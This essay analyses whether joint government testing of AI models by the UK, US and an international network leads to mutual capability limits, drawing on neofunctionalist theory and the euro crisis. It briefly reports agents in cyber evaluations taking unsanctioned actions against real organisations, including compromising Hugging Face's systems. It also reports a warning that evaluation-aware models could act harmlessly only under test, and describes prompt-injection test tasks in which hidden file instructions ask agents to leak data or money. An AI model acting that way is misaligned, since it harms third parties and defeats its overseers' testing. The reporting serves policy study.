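# Does joint AI testing lead governments to agree limits on AI capabilities?

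## What joint AI evaluation is, and what a limit on capabilities would be

In joint AI evaluation, two or more governments, or their testing institutes, examine the same advanced AI model, or develop tests and compare them. The United Kingdom and the United States agreed to work this way in April 2024, and ten members, including the European Union, now exchange methods through a standing international network. A limit on capabilities is a commitment not to train, use or release a model whose capabilities exceed a stated level, at least until stated conditions are met. Whether governments that evaluate models together tend to go on to agree limits depends on what the tests measure and what a limit would forbid.

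### What a test measures

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) describes safety evaluations as empirical assessments of how AI systems behave and what they can do in areas such as cyber, chemical and biological misuse. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers try to find out whether a model can do something that could cause large-scale harm, such as give substantial help with a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack unaided.

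In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran such a test on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They used a cyber range called The Last Ones, a practice network of computers that a model tries to break into through weaknesses that experts have planted. The attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and CAISI (2026) estimated that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once. The most cyber-capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest openly downloadable model at such work, averaged 11.

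A score of 17 out of 32 is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was run. The practice network had no defenders, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a way in. CAISI therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The sample was also small. With one success in ten tries, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from under 1% to about 45%. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post for CAISI, Keller, Steed and Bergman complain that many evaluators never say precisely what they measured, and that many evaluations lack a human baseline for comparison.

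The score also depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do through prompts, tools and further training. AISI found in 2026 that raising the cap on the computing power an AI agent may use during a test changes its measured ability, and even how fast the whole field seems to be moving. Testers also switch off a model's safeguards where they can to bring out its full ability, as they did for the US models in the Kimi K3 comparison. Two institutes that test the same model with different computing budgets may reach different conclusions about it, which gives governments a practical reason to compare methods.

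Other tests are more like exams. Scale AI, a US company, worked with CAISI to build DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the roughly 30 models that Scale tested generally got about half of the questions right, and the best got about 67%. Answering these questions is further from actual harm than breaking into a network, because someone still has to do the chemistry in a laboratory.

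Tests of AI capabilities stop being useful once models can pass them, and lately this has happened quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, from the US company Anthropic, became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that building it took five months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, running with its safeguards off, then broke in on all 12 runs.

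### What governments can do together

Governments can share methods, run the same test separately, test one model together, or accept each other's results. Sharing methods needs the least trust, because nobody needs access to anyone else's model. The international network completed its first guidance document in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the document covers choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable and improving elicitation. Adan and colleagues still expected institutes to hold some things back, including elicitation techniques, because a rival could use them to build stronger systems.

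When institutes run the same test separately, a gap between their scores shows a difference in their methods. When they test a model together, they also pool staff and tools. AISI and its US counterpart published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Both relied on pre-deployment access, meaning that the developers let outside testers use the model before its release. Kimi K3, by contrast, was already publicly available when the two institutes tested it.

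A government that accepts another's results acts on findings it has not reproduced. Adan and colleagues argued for the milder step of sharing some results, so that an institute without access to a model could stay informed. They saw two obstacles. Companies may be less willing to volunteer their models if the findings are shared abroad, and governments may not want to share findings that bear on national security. Even if governments overcome both obstacles, sharing results only informs them of a danger and does not oblige them to act.

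### Thresholds, safeguards and limits

A capability threshold is a stated level of a dangerous capability at which something is supposed to change. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, which a model can reach in either of two ways. The model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human help. Or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

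OpenAI announced on September 1, 2026 that its Astra model had crossed that line. By then, the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections. It planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to selected testers at first. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the safeguards as sufficient for release.

A duty to add safeguards is weaker than a capability limit, because the developer can carry on once it has put protections around the model, and the model keeps its ability. A limit requires the developer to stop at a stated level until the conditions for going further are met. The two can look alike for a while. OpenAI's delay worked as a limit while it lasted, but OpenAI wrote the condition itself and decided when it had been met. A rule is a limit if the developer must hold back for as long as the safeguards aren't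 good enough, even if that means indefinitely.

Limits differ in what they restrain. A limit on public release is the narrowest, since the developer can still use the model. It matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights (the numbers that make a model work) and no one can recall the copies.

OpenAI names two routes to severe cyber harm: malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. The second is possible before a model is released, so a limit on internal use would cover risks that a limit on release would miss. In August 2026 OpenAI paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. Testing carries this risk too. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

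A limit on further training aims to prevent a model from gaining the ability. In 2026, OpenAI stopped certain training for two weeks after agents running a cyber evaluation compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held back some larger training runs for longer. OpenAI was responding to the incident, and no capability threshold was involved. A training limit tied to a threshold is harder to apply because testers can only measure an ability once a model has it. The developer would have to test at intervals during training or stop based on a forecast.

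A limit on computing power avoids that difficulty by restricting an input that officials can measure, in chips or calculations, before a model exists. But computing power is only a proxy for capability. Better methods get more capability from the same computing power, and AISI's finding about test budgets implies that if a cap covered only training, developers could still increase capability by using more computing power when the model runs.

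Any of these limits can be mutual, meaning that rival states accept it on condition that the others keep it too. A mutual limit needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are keeping the agreement. Internal use and training would be much harder to check than public release, because they happen inside a company, while a release is visible to everyone.

### The testing bodies

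AISI, founded in 2023, is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It studied more than 30 advanced systems in roughly its first two years.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most documents on joint testing use the older abbreviation. Its agreements with developers are voluntary. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which fits poorly with any future role in preparing an international limit. According to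 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and in November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

The Network is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It dates from November 2024, and the UK coordinates it. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), a UK government press release, lists its members as the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya, France and the European Union.

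The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Unlike AISI and CAISI, it has legal powers over developers, including the power to demand information and to evaluate models itself.

China is outside the Network and has no single counterpart to these institutes. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Chinese institutions unveiled in February 2025, is an association of existing bodies and does not test models itself. Several of its members do test models, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* highlights the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as building real testing capacity.

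Asia Society also describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know most about testing models often lack the power to make decisions about them. CAISI can make recommendations, but it cannot license a model or block its release. The officials who would detect a crossed threshold therefore mostly lack the authority to promise a limit.

### The argument in four steps

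The argument that joint testing leads to limits starts with what testers need to do their work. On this argument, testing could lead to limits even if nobody involved wanted them at first.

Joint tests are supposed to lead to early access. Testers who receive a model after its release can describe a danger but can no longer help keep the model off the market, and they may also see less of it. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the two institutes ran only some of their cyber tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single set of 41 tasks. For the Zero Energy test, AISI had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off. Governments that want joint tests of that quality need terms on which developers will give models to more than one government early.

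Shared tests are then supposed to lead to shared thresholds. Two governments can agree that a model reached step 17 and still disagree about whether that is alarming, and while they disagree, the shared score doesn't lead them to act together. Adan and colleagues thought that collaboration could help establish shared expectations about appropriate thresholds, but that the Network should leave aside the question of how much risk is acceptable, because the answer depends more on values than on evidence.

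Once governments share a threshold, they need to decide what happens when a model crosses it, because a threshold without a consequence doesn't limit anything. They would do this through an if-then commitment, a promise to take a specific action if a model reaches the threshold. That action could range from a warning to a halt in training.

The last step depends on what a country would lose by holding back alone. If it responds by keeping its best model off the market while a rival releases one just as capable, it loses sales and perhaps military advantage, and the world is hardly safer. Its government will want the rival to promise to hold back too, either before it acts or soon afterwards, and that would make the limit mutual.

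The argument depends on all four steps, so modest doubts about each compound. If each step had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance of joint tests leading to a mutual limit would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

### What would show that the logic binds

Political scientists speak of functional linkage when one task works badly, or not at all, unless governments also agree on another. At each step, the next agreement is required if the existing work fails without it, useful if the work goes better with it, and avoidable if governments have a substitute that works about as well.

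The logic holds where governments tried to go no further than their existing agreement, found that testing they valued was failing, and made the next agreement for that reason. If this happened, institutes would report that they could not do their job on existing terms, and officials would cite the problem when they changed the terms. The fact that a limit came after joint testing proves little by itself. If governments tested together for years and then agreed a limit in the month after a catastrophe, the catastrophe would be the better explanation.

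Governments have stopped joint testing from leading toward limits if the testing continues, the participants are satisfied with it, and the next agreement does not come. They can do this by leaving thresholds to the companies. When AISI published its Zero Energy results, for example, it said that they supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating, so a government test was used to apply a threshold set by a company. Governments can also respond to a crossed threshold with safeguards, which are less burdensome than a limit and give them less reason to seek a promise from a rival. Or they can test or publish less, so that they have fewer findings to respond to. A refusal to discuss limits is weaker evidence than any of these, because pressure may take years to build. Whether the testers' own work suffers in the meantime is more telling.

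## How a technical task can create pressure for a wider agreement

Work on a narrow technical task can lead governments into a wider agreement, a process political scientists call functional spillover. Governments agree on one task, find that it works badly by itself, and make a second agreement to fix the problem. The idea comes from the study of international organisations, above all the European Union. Scholars have argued since the 1950s about how often spillover happens, and the idea's leading defenders now think it happens only under certain conditions.

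### From common needs to self-interest

In *A Working Peace System* (1943), a pamphlet, the political scientist David Mitrany proposed keeping the peace without a world government. He wanted to begin with practical needs, such as transport, and give each one its own international agency, while many of his contemporaries wanted states to hand power to a federation. His approach became known as functionalism. As Rosenboim recounts in *From the Private to the Public and Back Again* (2013), Mitrany admired the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US agency that managed a river basin spanning several states, and thought that international cooperation on practical needs could "make frontiers meaningless".

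For Mitrany, the task determined the form of the organisation. Railways might need a continental body and aviation a worldwide one. Agencies that depended on each other would coordinate as the need arose, so nobody had to decide in advance how far cooperation should go. *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international*, a French reassessment, criticises Mitrany for implying that debate among experts can resolve political conflicts. Theiler (2022), in *International functionalism and democracy*, points out that Mitrany made no provision for democracy in the agencies he proposed.

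The American political scientist Ernst Haas explained cooperation by self-interest rather than the common needs Mitrany had emphasized. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), he studied the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six Western European countries had pooled control of those two industries, and described an "expansive logic of sector integration". A common market in coal works poorly if railways charge extra to carry foreign coal, so governments that wanted the market to work had a reason to agree on transport too. In *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964), a study of the International Labour Organization, Haas rejected the idea that technical work can stand apart from politics. He thought cooperation spreads when people with influence expect to gain from it. This revised theory became known as neofunctionalism.

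In Leon Lindberg's standard 1963 definition, spillover occurs when governments can secure their original goal only by taking further action, which then creates a need for more. He added two conditions, which Niemann and Schmitter discuss in *Neofunctionalism* (2009). The original task must depend on other areas of policy, and the member states must have the will to proceed. The second condition makes the theory easier to believe, but the theory then explains less, because the will to proceed is a large part of what needs explaining. Haas and Lindberg also expected interest groups and ambitious officials to push for wider agreements, but the argument about AI testing depends on pressure from the task itself.

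At first Haas thought spillover was more or less automatic. He predicted that a political community would emerge in Europe within the 12 years the Treaty of Rome allowed for building a common market. Instead, the French president Charles de Gaulle withdrew his representatives from Community meetings in 1965, which paralysed the Community's work for months. In 1975 Haas published *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory*, and he came to think that scholars should study interdependence among states more broadly. His former student Schmitter (2002), in *Neo-Neo-Functionalism*, counted a second declaration of obsolescence in 2001. Haas relented in 2004, when he wrote that later revisions had given the neofunctionalist tradition "a new lease on life". Ben Rosamond argues that even the early work is richer than the simplified version most discussions repeat.

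Those revisions dropped the claim that spillover is automatic. Schmitter argued that a theory of integration should also explain disintegration, and he allowed for governments that carry on without a clear direction, retreat from earlier commitments or settle into a stable arrangement without integrating further. Arne Niemann added that functional pressure has no effect until decision-makers find it compelling and act on it.

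### A currency without common bank supervision

The euro is an example of a first agreement that performed badly until governments added a second. When eleven countries adopted it in 1999, they gave control of monetary policy to the European Central Bank (ECB) but left the supervision of banks to national authorities. Over the next decade banks did more business across borders, while each supervisor still looked mainly at its own country. Niemann and Ioannou (2015), in *European economic integration in times of crisis*, describe the result as a trilemma, a term from the economist Dirk Schoenmaker. The euro countries wanted integrated financial markets, national control over financial policy and a stable financial system, but could not have all three at once.

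During the financial crisis, some governments had to rescue large banks, which increased government debt. Investors began to doubt that these governments could repay, so government bonds lost value. This weakened the banks that held the bonds and made another rescue more likely. Members of the euro had given up the option of easing the strain by letting a national currency fall in value. The crisis also kept the ECB's interest-rate decisions from affecting borrowing costs across the euro area as they normally would.

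Governments first tried smaller remedies. They turned committees of national supervisors into European authorities with more independence and power. In May 2010 they agreed an emergency fund for countries that could no longer borrow affordably. When the president of Cyprus asked for a few days to think it over, the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, refused because the markets would reopen after the weekend. The fund brought a short respite, but investors soon resumed their attacks on the weaker countries' debts. Eventually the governments created a banking union, with supervision by the ECB and a common system, backed by its own fund, for dealing with failing banks.

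Niemann and Ioannou judge the strength of such a link by four factors: how much governments care about the original goal, how far that goal depends on the other policy area, whether governments could reach it by other means, and whether the main decision-makers accept the argument for going further. In the euro's case, all four indicated a strong link. Leaders wanted above all to save the currency. They could have left the system as it was, broken it up or divided it into a northern and a southern euro, but they thought each option too costly or too risky.

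In 1989, long before the crisis, a committee under Jacques Delors, then president of the European Commission, drew attention to the need for further integration. The issue had little influence on political debate for the next twenty years, because the euro's early years were prosperous and few people noticed the strain. The functional link existed throughout that time but did not by itself lead to common supervision.

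The crisis that led to the banking union came partly from outside, since the crash of 2008 began in the United States. But it was also partly a result of the incomplete first agreement. Divided supervision had let banks take on too much debt, and without common tools governments struggled to contain the damage. So the crisis doesn't explain the banking union independently of the link between the two agreements.

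Andrew Moravcsik, the best-known modern critic of neofunctionalism, explains European agreements by what the member governments want. He argues that their preferences come mainly from economic interests at home, and that the outcome depends on how well each government can bargain. Parts of the euro story fit this account well. The rescue funds were deals between governments, and in the talks on the Fiscal Compact, a treaty on national budgets, the Commission never fully got its way when it disagreed with the German-led coalition.

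Neofunctionalists reply that earlier agreements change what governments want. No government would have cared about saving the euro if it had never adopted it, and firms that had come to rely on the currency lobbied hard to save it. Schmitter argues that if Moravcsik took full account of firms and associations that work across borders, his theory would be almost indistinguishable from neofunctionalism. This is a good answer to the claim that governments' preferences come only from domestic politics, but it does not explain why governments under the same pressure ask for different things, as Lindberg himself conceded in 1970.

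### How strong a link has to be

Euro-area leaders came to see common bank supervision as necessary for the euro to survive. The EU's single market, by contrast, does not need a single currency. Sharing one makes trade easier because firms no longer have to worry about exchange rates, but the market operated before the euro existed, and Denmark and Sweden have stayed in it while keeping their own currencies.

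A link is suggestive if the first task only raises a question about the second. During the euro crisis, several leaders said that a common currency should lead to political union. Niemann and Ioannou note that few of them defined political union well. The French president, François Hollande, placed it after the fiscal, banking and social unions. Governments built the banking union, the euro survived, and they have since been able to leave the question of political union open.

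A raised question is the weakest kind of link because the original work can continue without an answer, so there is no deadline for finding one. Raising the question also doesn't make any particular answer more likely. Officials may decide that the second agreement is a bad idea, or that someone else should deal with it. Countries that share weather forecasts might well ask whether they should compensate one another for storm damage, but their forecasts will be just as accurate if they never agree.

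Much of the argument that joint testing leads to limits on AI relies on one question raising another. Sharing test scores raises the question of which scores should count as thresholds, and setting thresholds raises the question of what should happen when a model crosses one. But testers can move on to the next model without an answer to either question. The pressure on governments to agree would be stronger if, until they did, developers stopped supplying models or institutes couldn't compare their results.

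Links that look required may also be avoidable, which is why Niemann and Ioannou's question about other solutions is important. For example, two countries that need comparable test results could have a single institute test for both, or they could agree on a method and test separately.

The number of possible links also grows quickly as governments cooperate on more subjects. Among n areas of policy there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four areas give six possible links and eight give 28. Niemann and Schmitter, drawing on work by Paul Pierson, suggest that this is one reason spillover may have become more likely as European integration went on. Many of the pairs may have little to do with each other, but a network that only compares AI tests still has far fewer chances of spillover than the EU, which deals with many subjects, including farming and asylum.

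### When a government would rather quit

A small model with invented numbers can illustrate what a government might do under pressure. Suppose a task is worth v₀ to a government without the extension and v₁ with it, before subtracting the extension's drawbacks, which amount to c. Quitting is worth 0. The government extends only if v₁ − c is greater than both v₀ and 0.

| Value without the extension (v₀) | Value with it (v₁) | Cost of extending (c) | Net value of extending (v₁ − c) | Best choice |
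|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Extend |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Stay put |
| −1 | 5 | 7 | −2 | Abandon the task |

When the task is worth 2 by itself, the extension adds 3 to its value. The government accepts the extension if its drawbacks amount to 2, but not if they amount to 4. In the second case it keeps an arrangement that works less well than it could, and has no reason to regret this because the drawbacks would outweigh the gain. Many useful links between a technical task and a wider agreement probably end without an extension for this reason.

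When the task is worth −1 by itself, the link is required, because the government is worse off than with no agreement. But at a cost of 7, extending would leave it at −2, so it does best to abandon the task. A required link gives a government a reason not to keep the task without extending, but whether it extends or quits depends on the cost of extending.

A worse failure of the first task doesn't make the government more willing to extend it. If v₀ fell from −1 to −10, the government would still reject an extension with a burden above 5, because it could quit and get 0. A suggestive link is even weaker. The extension does nothing for the original task, so v₁ equals v₀, and a government with no other reason to extend would reject an extension that carried any burden at all.

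However, leaving can also harm a government. Suppose leaving is worth −6 to it, staying put −4 and extending the agreement −2. It would then choose to extend, although it would lose under every option. The euro countries were in a similar position, since a break-up would have done great damage to banks, firms and public finances. Leaving a voluntary arrangement for testing AI models does governments much less harm, so they are less likely to be forced into a larger agreement.

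All of these values are what the government believes them to be, so the model reflects Niemann's point about perception. A government can believe that one policy requires another more strongly than the facts justify. When the European Community set out to abolish checks at its internal borders, governments concluded that they also needed common policies on external borders, visas and asylum, and they acted on that conclusion. A country that stops checking arrivals from its neighbours depends on its neighbours' checks, and governments feared that people refused asylum in one country would apply again in another. Niemann and Schmitter accept that this reasoning was strong, but they also report the objection that Europe's borders had always been porous, so abolishing the checks changed less than people thought.

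A government can also refuse the first step because it expects further steps to follow. In the negotiations that led to the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997, several governments saw benefits in giving the European Community authority over external trade in services. Some of them refused, partly because they feared that the Commission would then use this authority to regulate services inside their own countries. In the model, a government does not start a task worth 2 to it if it expects others to force an extension that leaves it at −2. Telling governments that joint AI testing leads to limits could likewise make those that oppose limits refuse to take part in testing.

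### Security among rivals

Stanley Hoffmann, a political scientist at Harvard, raised the objection most relevant to AI in essays published in 1964 and 1966. He argued that neofunctionalists underestimated nationalism and states' attachment to their sovereignty. Governments may accept an uncertain process in trade, where a gain on one product can make up for a loss on another. But Hoffmann thought they would rather rely on themselves in matters of national survival, because no gain elsewhere compensates for a loss of security. He also expected outside pressures to divide European states, since each would respond differently.

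De Gaulle's boycott seemed to confirm that functional pressure works only on technical matters that draw little public attention. Later neofunctionalists answer that the Community still went on to gain new tasks and powers. The euro crisis is stronger evidence against the claim, because control of money and public spending is central to sovereignty and the dispute was highly public. If the claim were right, governments should have resisted functional pressure in that crisis.

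But governments that disagree about money need not fear an attack from one another. Schmitter's list of the conditions that made Western Europe unusually favourable to integration includes democratic governments and an outside organisation that handled the region's external security. The members also trusted one another not to use force, so they worried less about which of them gained more. The record between hostile parties is disputed. Gezim Visoka and John Doyle argued that the EU was making a "neo-functional peace" through the talks it hosts between Serbia and Kosovo. Bergmann and Niemann challenged both Visoka and Doyle's reading of the theory and some of their evidence in *From Neo-Functional Peace to a Logic of Spillover in EU External Policy* (2018), even though Niemann is one of neofunctionalism's main defenders.

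Between rivals, any advantage that the other side might gain counts against extending cooperation. A country that accepted a limit on its AI systems could lose its lead if a rival cheated, and that loss could easily outweigh everything it gains from better tests. Britain and the United States, which already test models together, come close to meeting Schmitter's conditions. But a mutual limit would have to hold between the United States and China, which do not come close to meeting them.

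## From testing together to access before release

If joint testing leads to wider agreements, the first should set terms on which governments can get access to models before release. Governments need such terms most for open-weight models, because a finding that arrives after release comes too late. The need is smaller for models that run on their developers' own servers, as most of the strongest do, because the developer can still add safeguards or switch the model off after release.

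In June 2026, days after Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department blocked foreign access to them, which forced a shutdown. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that officials had found ways to bypass the safeguards. If that was why the department acted, a government can still act on a finding after release. But the reason is uncertain, because the department lifted its controls on July 1 without having explained them to the company, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026).

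Acting late also gives attackers time to use the model, and takes it away from customers who have come to rely on it. So testers who hope to inform a model's release need early access if the model is open-weight, and would find it very useful if the model is hosted. Institutes that only want to compare their methods don't need early access.

### What each level of access shows

Access can mean anything from an ordinary user's account to a copy of the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers often get limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous and their conclusions less certain.

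| Level of access | What testers can find out | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary user can get from the model, with its safeguards on | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
| Version without safeguards | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | Whether more training would bring out more ability |
| Visible reasoning | How the model reached an answer, and often why it failed | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
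| Further training | How much ability a determined attacker could add or uncover | What goes on inside the model |
| Weights | Which internal activity goes with a behaviour, and what happens when testers alter it | What most of that activity means |

Testers may have some of these without others. For instance, a developer can train a model further on the testers' behalf without giving them the weights.

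Two governments can test the same model and get very different results if their levels of access differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 20% of a set of questions about weapons through its public interface and 70% with its safeguards off. An institute with only the public version would report 20%, its partner would report 70%, and both would be right. The 20% describes the product while its safeguards hold, and the 70% describes what an attacker gets if they fail or if someone steals the model.

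Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Testers who can read this reasoning can tell whether a model failed because it lacked knowledge or because its tools broke. They may also notice when a model recognises that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, warned that a deceptive model with this ability could appear harmless in tests and behave differently in use. It concluded that outside testers need deeper access, including to the model's internal workings.

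Further training gives the best estimate of what a skilled attacker could achieve. Testers might train the model on a few hundred examples of a dangerous task and see how far its score rises. For an open-weight model, this is the most relevant estimate, because anyone who downloads the model can do the same.

Deeper access requires each side to trust the other more. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, describe this as a problem of mutual privacy. Developers want to protect their models, and testers want to keep their questions secret because a test loses its value once a developer can train on it. If testers work through the developer's servers, the developer may see the questions. If they run the weights on their own machines, the questions stay secret, but each government that receives the weights adds another place from which the model could be stolen.

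### Who has to consent

The developer has the model, so it decides first whether to share it. In the United States and Britain, developers submit models for testing voluntarily. The developer's home government can then forbid or delay sharing with foreigners, as the Commerce Department did in June. The partner government has to keep the model secure and accept the developer's conditions on publishing the results.

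The European Union has another route to access, since its AI Office can evaluate models under the AI Act. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

The best practical reason to expect an international agreement is that a common framework could replace separate deals between governments and developers. If each of the Network's ten members wanted early access to the models of five developers, they would need 50 deals, whereas two governments would need only ten. The pressure for a framework therefore depends on how many governments want early access, and the Network's own exercises have given its members little reason to ask for it.

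### The Network's three joint exercises

The Network ran its pilot in October and November 2024 on Llama-3.1 405B, an openly downloadable model from Meta. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), staff from the American, British and Singaporean institutes used three public tests. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions with no answer, to see whether the model invents one. MMMLU covers 14 languages.

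On the mathematics problems, Singapore first measured 89.9% accuracy, while the UK measured 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The three teams compared their code and the model's answers. They traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text, and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

On the reading test, the model scored 82.7 when the US institute ran it, 77.5 when Singapore's did and 73.3 when the UK's did, on a scale that combines two kinds of accuracy. The American team had spent more time refining its instructions and had told the model to reason step by step. The gap came from this difference in effort, so debugging could not remove it. In the language test, which only the US institute ran, the model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

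The institutes knew that at least two of the tests were probably too easy to distinguish between strong models. They used them anyway, because they wanted to learn how to run a test together.

Singapore, Japan and the UK led a second exercise, on languages, for a meeting in Paris in February 2025. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Cantonese and Telugu. Members produced 6,000 translated prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Another language model graded the answers, and people fluent in each language checked its grades. The automated scores looked similar across most languages, but the reviewers found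 mistakes in the grading for several, especially Telugu and Farsi. The reviewers' own grades also had weaknesses, because they judged a single run in each language and some languages had few reviewers.

The UK also tested Mistral Large's hacking ability. It ran 40 tasks from Cybench, a public benchmark, ten times in English and ten times in Korean. It then ran 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark ten times each. The Network warned readers not to take any of the results as a sign that a model was unsafe or fit for release.

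The third exercise, in July 2025, was the largest the members had run. It tested agents, AI systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes how the work was divided, with Singapore leading on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the UK leading on cyberattacks. Singapore's part used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools in nine languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists task counts that add up to 158, so most of the 1,500 are translations of the same tasks.

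In some of these tasks, a user made a harmless request, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. The agent failed if it obeyed the hidden instruction or refused the user's request. When a user asked directly for something harmful, the agent passed only if it refused outright.

The agents did badly, passing about 40% of the tasks in English. In their best languages, the larger model passed about 57% and the smaller one about 35%. The best results in the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversations, were around 99%, though the models and topics were different. The two automated judges were also unreliable. They disagreed with the human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were too lenient in most languages. Safety in English was only marginally better than in other languages, so an institute that relied on these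 judges alone could easily get the comparison wrong.

For the cyber tests, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office gave two open-source models ten attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Doubling the token limit produced almost no further successes. However, in 13 to 40% of the failed tasks, the models had run into faults in the test machines, so the scores may be too low. The testers could see these faults because they had full records of what the models did.

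None of the three exercises is known to have used an unreleased model. Anyone could download the models in the first two. In the third, the institutes concealed the names of six models but described four as open. The other two had closed weights, but neither UK AISI nor Seah and colleagues describe them as unreleased. Seah and colleagues also cite the developers' statements about the languages these two models support, which suggests that the models were existing products.

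The members wanted better methods from these exercises, and they got them without asking any company for access to a model before release. The United States, whose companies build most of the leading models, helped lead the pilot but is not among the participants in the agent exercise. The other members could carry on without it because they needed only what an ordinary customer could get from those companies. If joint testing stayed at this level, the question of early access would never arise.

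### Early access for two governments

The joint US–UK tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024 depended on early access. They examined the models' ability to help with biology, cyberattacks and software development. The US institute got its access through agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI announced in August 2024, as MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* recounts. The British institute relied on its own voluntary arrangements. The two governments' memorandum of April 2024 helped them work together but gave neither a right of access to any company's model.

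The institutes published their findings only after each release. Anthropic released its model on October 22, 2024, and the findings came out on November 19. OpenAI released o1 on December 5, and the findings came out on December 18. The tests could have influenced the companies' decisions before release, but not through public pressure.

By 2026 the American testing programme had become larger and more national. In May, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models not yet released. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. Staff from across the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing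 in classified settings.

A June 2026 executive order provided for voluntary classified testing. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

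Classified tests let officials use secret knowledge, for instance about weapons, that they could never put in a public benchmark. But a foreign institute can join such a test only if Washington shares the secrets. Because the framework is unpublished, other governments also can't easily tell what American testers look for or match their methods. Better early access for one government can therefore make joint testing harder.

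Political control of the testers may have a similar effect. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the administration had asked staff at the US centre to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. A partner institute would have more reason to repeat the centre's tests than to rely on its results.

### Who obtained Claude Mythos Preview

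Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and declined to release it to the public. Within weeks, the model had found thousands of security flaws, including in major operating systems, according to RTÉ's *Fail Safe*. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected companies and agencies so they could repair their own systems.

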